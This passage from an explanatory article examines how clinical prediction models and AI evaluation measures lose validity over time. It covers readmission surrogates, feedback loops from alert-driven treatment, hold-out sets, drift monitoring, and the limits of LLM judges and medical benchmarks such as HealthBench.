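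The first model, LACE+, predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge. Researchers had developed it in Ontario, and Vanderbilt had recalibrated it to its own patients. The study ran from January 2018 to March 2022. For the first two and a half years, the observed-to-expected ratio of readmissions varied from month to month without a significant trend, but in the last year it may have started to fall. Davis and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt may have been preventing more readmissions, or that the model may have been becoming less well calibrated. Their data also missed readmissions to other hospitals, so the ratio would have fallen if more patients had gone elsewhere. Treatment prompted by a model's own predictions can also lower the ratio, though Vanderbilt used LACE+ for benchmarking, not to guide care.

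The other model, VSAIL, predicts suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Its developers tracked the number needed to screen, which is how many patients the model flags for each true case (1 divided by the PPV). The monthly median was 19 during the first year, a PPV of about 5%. The number jumped in February 2021, and the median from then on was 136, a PPV of about 0.7%.

The cause was organisational, as Vanderbilt had begun to run the model on a much broader group of patients, among whom suicidal behaviour was presumably rarer. The median within the original group was 22, so the model had hardly changed. An automatic alarm set at, say, 40 would have flagged the model as failing. The researchers suggest that the higher number might still be acceptable, but that the hospital should reconsider whether the benefit justifies the work.

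### Care that moves elsewhere

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, fines hospitals whose readmission rates for certain conditions are higher than expected. Its measure counts only inpatient admissions. Hospitals can keep a patient "under observation", which Medicare treats as outpatient care even when the patient is on the same ward as inpatients and is cared for by the same staff. Other Medicare rules encouraged hospitals to use observation for short stays, and observation became more common in the same years as the fines.

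To see how much this mattered, Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, calculated 30-day readmissions in two ways, using 8.9 million hospital stays. These are the adjusted rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the first conditions that Medicare targeted:

| | January 2009 to March 2010 | October 2012 to December 2015 | Change (percentage points) |
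|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only | 22.14% | 20.65% | −1.48 |
| Observation stays included | 23.32% | 22.66% | −0.66 |

More than half of the apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers counted observation stays. On the official count, readmissions had also fallen by 0.35 points more for the targeted conditions than for others, but there was no significant difference once observation stays were included.

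*The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* cites earlier researchers who thought the growth in observation was too small to explain the fall in readmissions. Sabbatini and colleagues' unadjusted figures suggest otherwise for these three conditions. The share of patients who returned for observation rose from 1.7% to 2.9%, while the share readmitted as inpatients fell from 22.3% to 20.1%. The rise was a little over half the size of the fall.

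Hospitals probably did not increase observation stays to avoid fines. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, found similar growth in observation stays for conditions with and without a penalty. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, a commentary on their study, argues that the measure is inaccurate even when hospitals use observation properly.

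Judging an AI system on readmissions would repeat the error. If a model had been perfectly calibrated for these patients in 2009, its observed-to-expected ratio would have fallen to about 0.93 on the official count, but only to 0.97 when observation stays are included.

Moving care out of inpatient wards can also make a hospital look worse. UK hospitals increasingly treat emergency patients in same-day units. In an audit of 188 hospital sites, *Provision of medical same day emergency care services within the UK* found that 29.8% of unplanned medical patients had their first assessment in such a unit, and that 82.4% of those assessed there went home without an overnight admission. Suppose that 30 of every 100 inpatients used to stay for one day and the other 70 for six days, an average of 4.5 days. If the 30 move to a same-day unit, the average inpatient stay rises to six days. A discharge-planning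 tool judged on that average would seem to have failed, even though no patient is staying longer.

Same-day patients can also be missing from readmission figures. *Clinical outcomes of adults accessing acute medical same-day emergency care*, a 2026 study of 43,970 adults at two English hospitals, compared same-day patients with patients admitted for up to 48 hours. About 10% of each group came back within 30 days with a related problem. A measure that starts from inpatient discharges would count only the second group's returns. Hospital-at-home programmes, which treat acutely ill people in their own homes, could create the same gap if their patients don't count as inpatients.

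### Surrogates that lose their link to benefit

Readmission is a surrogate outcome. Hospitals track it because a patient who returns within a month may have gone home too early or without enough support. Better aftercare lowers the readmission rate and helps patients. Turning away someone who needs a bed also lowers the rate, and a patient who dies at home never counts as readmitted. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* reports a concern that fines encourage hospitals to avoid even necessary readmissions, which could increase deaths. This concern does not establish that deaths increased.

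In the Scottish troponin trial, changing the test identified more patients with heart damage but did not measurably help them. This is more direct evidence that a surrogate can improve without a clear benefit. A system rewarded for the number of cases it found would have scored higher after the change.

A model can also stay accurate but stop benefiting patients. Suppose a model picks out high-risk patients for a preventive drug, and the drug then becomes so cheap and safe that doctors give it to everyone. The model may still rank patients correctly, but no decision depends on the ranking any more. Davis and colleagues note that clinicians may recognise that a model has stopped being useful even though its performance has held up, which is a reason to ask them regularly whether it still helps.

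### Targets that nearly everyone reaches

A measure is also less useful when almost everyone does well on it, and official programmes sometimes retire measures for that reason. In the Netherlands, van Dijk and colleagues found that 1.0% to 1.1% of patients died in hospital after coronary bypass surgery without another procedure. The 16 Dutch centres averaged about 480 of these operations a year, so a typical centre would have about five deaths a year. Chance alone would usually put the number between one and ten. A centre with twice the normal death rate would exceed ten deaths in only about two years out of five. The CDC avoids the extreme version of this problem by not calculating a ratio of observed to predicted infections when the model predicts less than one infection.

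Most of Dong and colleagues' models had the same Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with a death counted as 1 and survival as 0. The researchers subtracted it from 1 so that higher was better. Four of the models scored 0.976, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.813 to 0.835.

The scores were high mainly because few patients died. Mortality was 2.76%, and a formula that gave every patient that same risk would score about 0.973. If a hospital set its target at 0.97, a model that couldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones would pass. Dong and colleagues report a much lower score of 0.814 for EuroSCORE II, but that is hard to reconcile with their own data. EuroSCORE II's predictions averaged about 3%, which is too low to produce such large errors when nearly all the patients survived.

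### Does recalibration solve the problem?

For a tool that tells patients their risk, updating the model is largely enough. A surgeon who quotes a 7.6% risk of death when the real figure is 2.8% needs a better formula. The EuroSCORE group acknowledges on its website that its models drift as patients and techniques change, and *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a July 2026 review, reports that the group has developed a third version.

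Scaling every prediction down by the same proportion may not be enough. Hickey, a statistician, updated a cardiac surgery model as new data arrived and found that baseline risk fell steadily. The extra risk from an urgent operation stayed about the same, but poor heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to add less risk than they did in the fixed model.

When a model is used to judge a hospital, the result depends on whose data the model is recalibrated to. In the example above, recalibrating to the current national average would raise Hospital A's ratio from 0.90 to 1.29. Recalibrating to Hospital A's own patients would set the ratio to 1, however high its mortality was. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend maintaining benchmarking models at the widest relevant level, and models that guide individual treatment more locally.

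Updating a national baseline can correct how hospitals compare with the country as a whole without much changing how they compare with each other. Sapiano and Donnelly calculated hospitals' 2022 infection ratios on both the 2015 and the 2022 baselines. For several infections, the ratios were generally higher on the 2022 baseline, but the hospitals' order barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98.

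Recalibration also doesn't change which outcome the model predicts. A model refitted to Medicare's official readmission count would predict inpatient readmissions accurately but still leave out patients who came back for observation, until someone decided to count them.

A 2026 refit of EuroSCORE II changed the outcome the model predicts as well as its formula. According to CTSNet, a website for heart and chest surgeons, researchers refitted the model on 45,016 Dutch bypass operations to predict death within 120 days, then tested it on 16,374 Swedish ones. The refitted model ranked patients about as well as the original and was better calibrated. The original overestimated in-hospital deaths among Dutch bypass patients but tended to underestimate 120-day deaths among high-risk patients. The longer period includes people who die after going home, whereas in-hospital mortality can fall simply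 because hospitals discharge patients sooner.

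## What happens when the AI system itself changes the outcome?

Treatment can also change because of the model's own predictions. If a doctor treats a patient because of an alert and the patient stays well, the hospital's records show an alert with no event after it, which counts as a false alarm. Researchers call such treatments confounding medical interventions, and they can make a good model look bad. If doctors instead withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, the patient may do badly because they weren't treated, and the model will look accurate.

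### How successful treatment looks like error

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which ward patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, which may prevent the drop.

Suppose such a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. If nobody acted on the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors treat all 100 flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations.

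| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% (40 of 50) | 67% (20 of 30) |
| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The model is identical in both columns. Its PPV halves because half of the correct alerts now look false. Sensitivity falls because the 20 prevented events no longer count as cases the model caught, while the 10 it missed remain. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay well, does not change because nobody treated those patients differently.

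A more effective treatment would lower both the PPV and the sensitivity. If it prevented all 40 events, both would be zero, and a monitoring team that looked only at accuracy would want to switch off the model even though it had done as much good as it could.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*, simulated this effect on a published model with an AUROC of 0.86. They altered its test data as if clinicians had treated some flagged patients and prevented some events. As the share of flagged patients treated and the treatment's success rate both approached 100%, the AUROC fell to 0.24. It fell far below 0.5 because most of the remaining events were among patients with low model scores.

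Retraining the model on these records can do harm. In the example, a retrained model would learn that patients like the 100 flagged ones have a 20% risk. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30%, doctors would no longer hear about these patients or treat them, and 40% would deteriorate. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston, in which retraining could improve a model at first but then make it worse.

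### Correcting the figures

Ansari and colleagues propose a way to recover the accuracy the model would have had if nobody had acted on it. In their notation, D is the event, A is an alert, and CE is the model's causal effect on the event rate among all patients. Two of their formulas are:

PPV = P(D|A) − CE/P(A)

Sensitivity = 1 − P(D|not A)P(not A)/(P(D) − CE)

In the example, the event rate falls from 5% to 3%, so CE is −0.02. The first formula starts from the observed PPV and adds back the prevented events. It divides them by the share of patients with an alert, because all of the prevented events were in that group:

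PPV = 0.20 − (−0.02)/0.10 = 0.40

In the second formula, P(D|not A)P(not A) is the share of all patients who deteriorated without an alert, here 10 in 1,000. P(D) − CE is the event rate there would have been without the model. Dividing one by the other gives the share of events that the model missed:

Sensitivity = 1 − 0.01/(0.03 + 0.02) = 0.80

Both results match the true figures. The negative predictive value needs no correction.

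Nobody can observe CE directly, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patients without the model. Ansari and colleagues calculate CE by multiplying the share of patients treated after launch by the average effect of treatment on those patients, then subtracting the same product for the period before launch. In the example, doctors treated nobody before launch and 10% of patients afterwards, and treatment lowered those patients' risk by 20 percentage points, so CE is 0.10 × −0.20, or −0.02.

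With this method, the hospital doesn't have to know which treatments the alerts prompted. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that this is usually impossible to record. For example, a surgeon can't say exactly how far a EuroSCORE figure influenced a decision to operate.

Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed PPV by about 65%. With a 65% error, a true PPV of 40% would appear to be 14%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones in all four scenarios, including one where a new laboratory marker also led clinicians to treat more patients.

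The simulations tested the method under easier conditions than it would face in a hospital, because the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that the model lacked. Real doctors notice when a patient looks grey or confused. If doctors tend to treat patients who are sicker than their records suggest, a comparison of treated and untreated patients will underestimate the benefit of treatment. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out such hidden differences.

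An error in the estimated treatment effect can hide a model's deterioration. Suppose the treatment in the example does nothing and the model has deteriorated, so its true PPV is 20%. A hospital that believes treatment lowers risk by 20 points would adjust the PPV to 40% and miss the failure. The resulting error is smaller when alerts change who gets a treatment more than how many people get it. For example, an alert cannot increase the number of admissions to an intensive care unit that is always full, so any constant error in the estimated benefit of admission largely cancels out.

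The formulas also assume that the outcome is a yes or no, that each patient gets one prediction, and that the model affects care only through its alerts. Epic's model rescores patients every 15 minutes, so the formulas can't be used directly on a model like that. The third assumption fails if staff pay less attention to patients without an alert. More of those patients might then deteriorate, and the negative predictive value would change after all. In two of the simulated scenarios, clinicians treated fewer patients without an alert and the corrected figures were still close to correct, but a larger shift could make them inaccurate.

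### Predictions that make themselves come true

A harmful model can keep its accuracy or even appear to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

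Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing ones do. Thirty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because growth rate now predicts survival better.

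Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital treated either everyone or no one before launch, and the mix of patients stays the same. They prove that if the treatment helps both patients with the feature and patients without it, and the hospital now treats only the group with the better predicted outcome, the AUROC will stay the same or rise, however accurate the model was before launch.

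Whether the policy does harm depends on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone, it has taken a useful treatment away from one group. If it used to treat no one, it has given one group a useful treatment. The AUROC rises either way. The researchers set out all the combinations:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
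| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The sepsis example belongs in the last row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. Few hospitals have ever treated everyone or no one, so the table will rarely apply exactly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for reviewing, in retrospect, a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation. But in their numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 even with treatment effects of ordinary size, which suggests that the problem does not depend on unusual treatments.

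They also prove that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has made no difference to patients. Either doctors are treating the same people as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose care changed. If the sepsis model's predicted risks were accurate at launch, it would have predicted 50 events. There were 30, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.6. It would have stayed at 1 only if the alerts had prevented nothing.

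Balcarcel and colleagues describe how retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Their hypothetical example uses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and has serious complications, so a hospital does not offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, such patients do not get ECMO, and they die. The hospital then retrains the model on records from those years, and the predicted chance of survival for these patients drops to 0%.

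ECMO might have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the hospital's records could not show it, because no such patient received the treatment. The correction for prevented events would not reveal the mistake of assuming that patients with a low chance of survival have little to gain from treatment, either. It estimates how well the model predicts outcomes without its influence on care, and the original prediction of 9% may have been quite accurate.

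### Measuring what happens to patients

For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, not just accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, a count of deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours would have exposed the problem at once. In the sepsis example, the number of patients who deteriorate falls from 50 to 30, which correctly suggests a benefit.

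The main objection is that outcomes also change for other reasons, as mortality from COVID-related sepsis did in Massachusetts. Outcomes also reveal little about the model itself, because a failure to improve may mean that the model is inaccurate, that staff ignore it, or that no effective treatment exists. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them, a fall in accuracy may be a sign of success.

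A randomised trial deals with the first problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes one with 15,965 hospital patients treated by 39 physicians. An AI system read each patient's electrocardiogram, and for half of the trial the physicians received a warning when the system predicted a high risk of death.

The trial randomly assigned individual patients to have these warnings sent or not. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group and 4.3% in the control group had died. The difference was mainly among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose death rate was about 31% lower with the warnings. One would expect this pattern if the warnings caused the improvement.

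Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour trials that randomise caregivers instead of patients, giving only some caregivers access to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues object that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time care may have changed enough to make the model outdated. A single trial also can't show whether a model is still working five years later.

### Withholding predictions at random

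A hospital could make the comparison permanent by withholding the model's output for a small random group of patients, often called a hold-out set. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, so the outcomes show how accurate its predictions are when nobody acts on them. Comparing the group with everyone else also shows whether the model helps, and no other method discussed here measures both accuracy and benefit so directly.

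In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) calculated how large a holdout group should be when it is used to retrain a model. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. If the group is too small, the retrained score will be inaccurate for everyone, and if it is too large, too many women will go without a score. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, they estimated that the best size was 10,271, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. They used synthetic data because they did not have the score's original data.

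Monitoring takes fewer patients, but withholding their alerts can do serious harm. To measure a PPV of 40% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital would need to withhold about 92 alerts. In the sepsis example, about 18 of those patients would deteriorate even though treatment would have kept them well.

The main objection to withholding scores for some patients is ethical. Chislett and colleagues note that doctors have a duty to use information that could help their patient, and that withholding a score benefits other people. Asking patients for consent would ease the concern, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data might be less accurate for everyone else. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or districts would let each doctor treat all patients alike, but the quality of care would then depend on where people live.

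Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that not having such a group can be the less ethical choice, because having one leaves only a few people without predictions, whereas a score that nobody can safely update becomes less accurate for everyone. Chislett and colleagues largely agree, and add that patients in the group can still have any treatment their doctor recommends. But they accept that withholding a score may be unjustifiable, even from volunteers, where going without it could cause serious harm.

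The objection is therefore strongest for something like a sepsis alert with a proven benefit, and weaker for a new model that nobody has shown to help patients. Few AI devices have been through trials that measured patient outcomes, so many hospitals could reasonably withhold predictions at random when they first introduce a model, and reconsider once they know whether it works.

Hospitals can sometimes get similar evidence without withholding anything. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes comparing patients whose scores fall just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the alert, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment that followed. This works best when doctors strictly follow the threshold. It measures the effect only for patients close to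 the threshold, so hospitals would learn little about the effect on those at the highest risk.

### Tests for a change over time

Another approach is to look only at untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment cannot have altered. These patients are mostly low-risk, however, so a PPV or AUROC calculated from them would not represent all patients. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by checking whether the risk among untreated patients with a given score changes over time.

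The researchers use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method long used in industrial quality control. It keeps a running total of the differences between the actual outcomes and those expected from the model's earlier performance. Chance differences tend to cancel out, but a lasting change makes the total grow until it crosses a limit and sets off an alarm. They set the limit so that the chance of a false alarm stays at a chosen level, such as 10% over the whole monitoring period.

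The test is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would deteriorate without treatment. The second allows doctors to choose sicker patients for treatment, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a certain score have a 40% risk without treatment, but those left untreated have a risk of only 30%. If the whole group's risk without treatment rises to 55% and the gap remains 10 points, the risk among untreated patients rises to 45%, and the test can still detect the 15-point increase.

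The test's main weakness is that it needs untreated patients at every level of risk. In the sepsis example, doctors treat all 100 flagged patients, so the test could not detect a change among them. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than it did with doctors who trusted the model less. When the change also affected low-risk patients, the doctors' trust made little difference.

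The researchers also tried the test on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019. The test raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had started in May. By then the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, the virus had affected many people's health, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The test could not show which of these was responsible. Ansari and colleagues object that such tests also don't estimate how much accuracy has changed.

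The choice of measure to test also matters. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts hospital readmission, where doctors can respond by booking an early follow-up appointment. Tracking the ordinary PPV and negative predictive value raised the alarm fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the PPV had already dropped when doctors began to act on the predictions. In other cases, it was among the slowest methods. The most reliable method checked whether predictions had become too extreme for any group of patients.

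In the simulations, deciding at random who got a follow-up appointment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without one, because ordinary practice left more patients without an appointment than randomisation did. A hospital considering an experiment on its patients can run similar simulations first to see whether the experiment would detect a failing model sooner.

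## What goes stale when the system writes text instead of predicting an event?

Every measure so far has checked a prediction against an event. A patient either developed sepsis or did not, even if the hospital recorded it badly. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, does not predict an event. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of system with a surgical risk calculator based on 1.4 million patients, whose records showed who had died or had a complication. Two good notes of the same visit may have hardly a sentence in common, and nothing that happens to the patient later will show which was better.

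### What takes the place of an outcome

Developers use substitutes. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually from clinicians, such as whether the note records the patient's allergies. A *reference answer* is an example of a good response. A *judge* is an AI model that grades the output against a rubric or a reference answer.

Clinicians could do the grading, but they are slow and expensive. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* puts the cost at $5 to $10 per answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a company whose scribe drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. Even at $5 a note, grading every note would cost over $5 million a week.

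AI agents, which can order tests or edit a patient's record, raise the same problem. A simple program can check some of their work, such as dose calculations. But an agent can reach the right answer in an unsafe way, so a judge may have to read every step it took.

Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a scribe whose note omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions, so the judge passes the note. If the developers then keep the highest-scoring version of the scribe's prompt, the omission may persist or become more common while the score goes up.

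### Outdated answers and missing criteria

The reference answers used to score a system can be wrong from the start. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The most common discrepancy was a missing fact. This is a strict standard, because a good note can leave out some of what the patient said. Still, an AI scribe could lose marks for recording an important fact that the reference note missed.

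A correct answer key goes out of date when medicine changes. The August 2026 definition of a heart attack, for example, no longer has numbered types, so a rubric written in July that gives a point for identifying a "type 2" heart attack would penalise an up-to-date answer. An outdated rubric lowers scores gradually as newer models learn the new definition, without the visible jump in the data that a change of diagnosis codes produces.

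Clinicians can find such errors by reading the answers that a benchmark marks wrong. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests whether models recognise patients who need urgent attention. Its first rule required a model to escalate a case if any of the three most likely diagnoses in the source dataset had a high severity rating. Clinicians noticed that some answers marked wrong looked right, and Cortico replaced the rule after an audit of 150 cases. A model now has to name a dangerous condition that fits the case, so a model that flags every patient with the same code scores zero.

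Users also bring tasks that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that people change what they ask and expect as they get used to a model. They don't measure how fast this happens, but an audit of three commercial scribes shows how a rubric could become outdated. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found ten remote consultations in which two of the products had recorded the patient's history as physical examination findings. Someone writing a rubric for clinic visits would have little reason to include a check that an examination had taken place. If the clinic later moved some appointments to the telephone, the judge could pass notes with this error.

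### From HealthBench to HealthBench Professional

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models get too good at it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released HealthBench in 2025. It consists of realistic health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. One subset, Hard, has the most challenging conversations, and another, Consensus, uses criteria that at least two physicians validated. These are the scores, in per cent, that OpenAI published for GPT-5 and some of its predecessors:

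| Model | Released | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 thinking, small version | August 2025 | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5 thinking | August 2025 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

Scores on Consensus were already close to the maximum. The small version of GPT-5 thinking scored slightly higher on Consensus than the full version, but lower on the whole benchmark and clearly lower on Hard. When most answers pass, small differences in score are weak evidence of which model is better.

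The comparison with doctors went out of date even faster. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors in September 2024 could improve the answers of then-current models by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models scored higher than the doctors without that editing.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, *HealthBench Professional*, based on conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. OpenAI chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its best models. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. In July 2026 LLM Reference,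 a website that tracks benchmark results, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 after adjusting for answer length.

The drop from 67.2 to 48.1 doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse, since the two tests have different cases and rubrics. Choosing hard cases leaves room for later models to score higher, but the score no longer estimates how often an ordinary answer is good. This choice may also affect comparisons between companies, because a case that is hard for OpenAI's models may be easier for another company's. OpenAI was still using both tests in June 2026, so the new one has supplemented the old one more than replaced it.

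According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), models already have near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. The paper offers a broader set of tasks, including writing notes and communicating with patients.

A high score may also mean that a model saw the questions in training, which is known as contamination. Test items often end up on the internet, where developers collect training data. Researchers at the FDA warn in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) that developers may optimise a model for a particular test at the expense of other tasks. HealthBench Professional is exposed to this risk because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes, its dataset is openly available. A rising score alone can't show whether a later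 model is better at medicine or has learned the answers.

### What judges miss

Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes to test whether judges notice missing information. Each pair had one intact note and one in which the researchers had removed, added or altered a fact. They tried eight judge designs, which differed in whether the judge had to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it graded the note once or eight times.

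The judges rated the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact (ties count as half, and chance is 50%). Telling the judges to check completeness did not solve the problem. The two designs that did so and gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged 40% to 42% of notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of intact notes.

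It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes. These figures may understate what judges can do. The eight designs ran without extended reasoning, and with a judge from another model family, one design caught about 20% of omissions while wrongly flagging less than 4% of intact notes.

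Judges do better when someone tells them which fact to look for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a panel of ten models checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. For one of the two systems that wrote the summaries, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with the majority view of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. In the chest pain example, a criterion about emergency instructions would therefore probably work better than one about whether the note is complete, but someone has to think of that criterion first.

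A judge can also agree with clinicians overall and still be a poor safeguard. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care in which the judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the judges had to give a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

Overall agreement can hide this because it depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Suppose a judge disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, missing five unsafe ones and wrongly failing five safe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none. Agreement is 90% in both cases. As a scribe improves and unsafe notes become rarer, the judge's agreement with clinicians may stay as high as it was at launch even though the judge now catches almost none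 of the unsafe notes.

### When the judge changes

A small change to a judge's instructions can change the results more than a new version of the scribe would. In their audit of scribes, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three products and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and 5,898 of its suggestions passed a filter for importance. Two AI judges from different model families then tried to refute each suggestion, with a third model to break ties, and 618 were confirmed. Because the first model had searched each note several times, it could report the same error more than once, and the 618 came to roughly 265 distinct errors. At least one appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

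The researchers then had one of the judges re-review the 1,295 suggested errors in 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction. The original instruction was to reject a suggestion if there was any defensible reason to do so. The new one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

| Judge | Instruction | Suggestions confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
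|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreaker | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Fox and colleagues don't regard any of these as the true error rate. The strict standard misses some real errors. Two clinicians reviewed, between them, 13 suggestions that the judges had rated important but rejected, and thought all 13 were real failures. The researchers deliberately drew this small sample from the more serious suggestions. Still, a hospital that reworded its judge's instructions could see the share of notes judged faulty rise overnight from about a quarter to nearly all.

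Replacing the model behind the judge also matters, as the table's first two rows show, and a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges from two model families on four sets of non-medical tasks. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases showed a statistically reliable improvement, both between the two smallest models in one family. On one set, that family's largest model was slightly less accurate than its smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%.

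### Tuning a system to its judge

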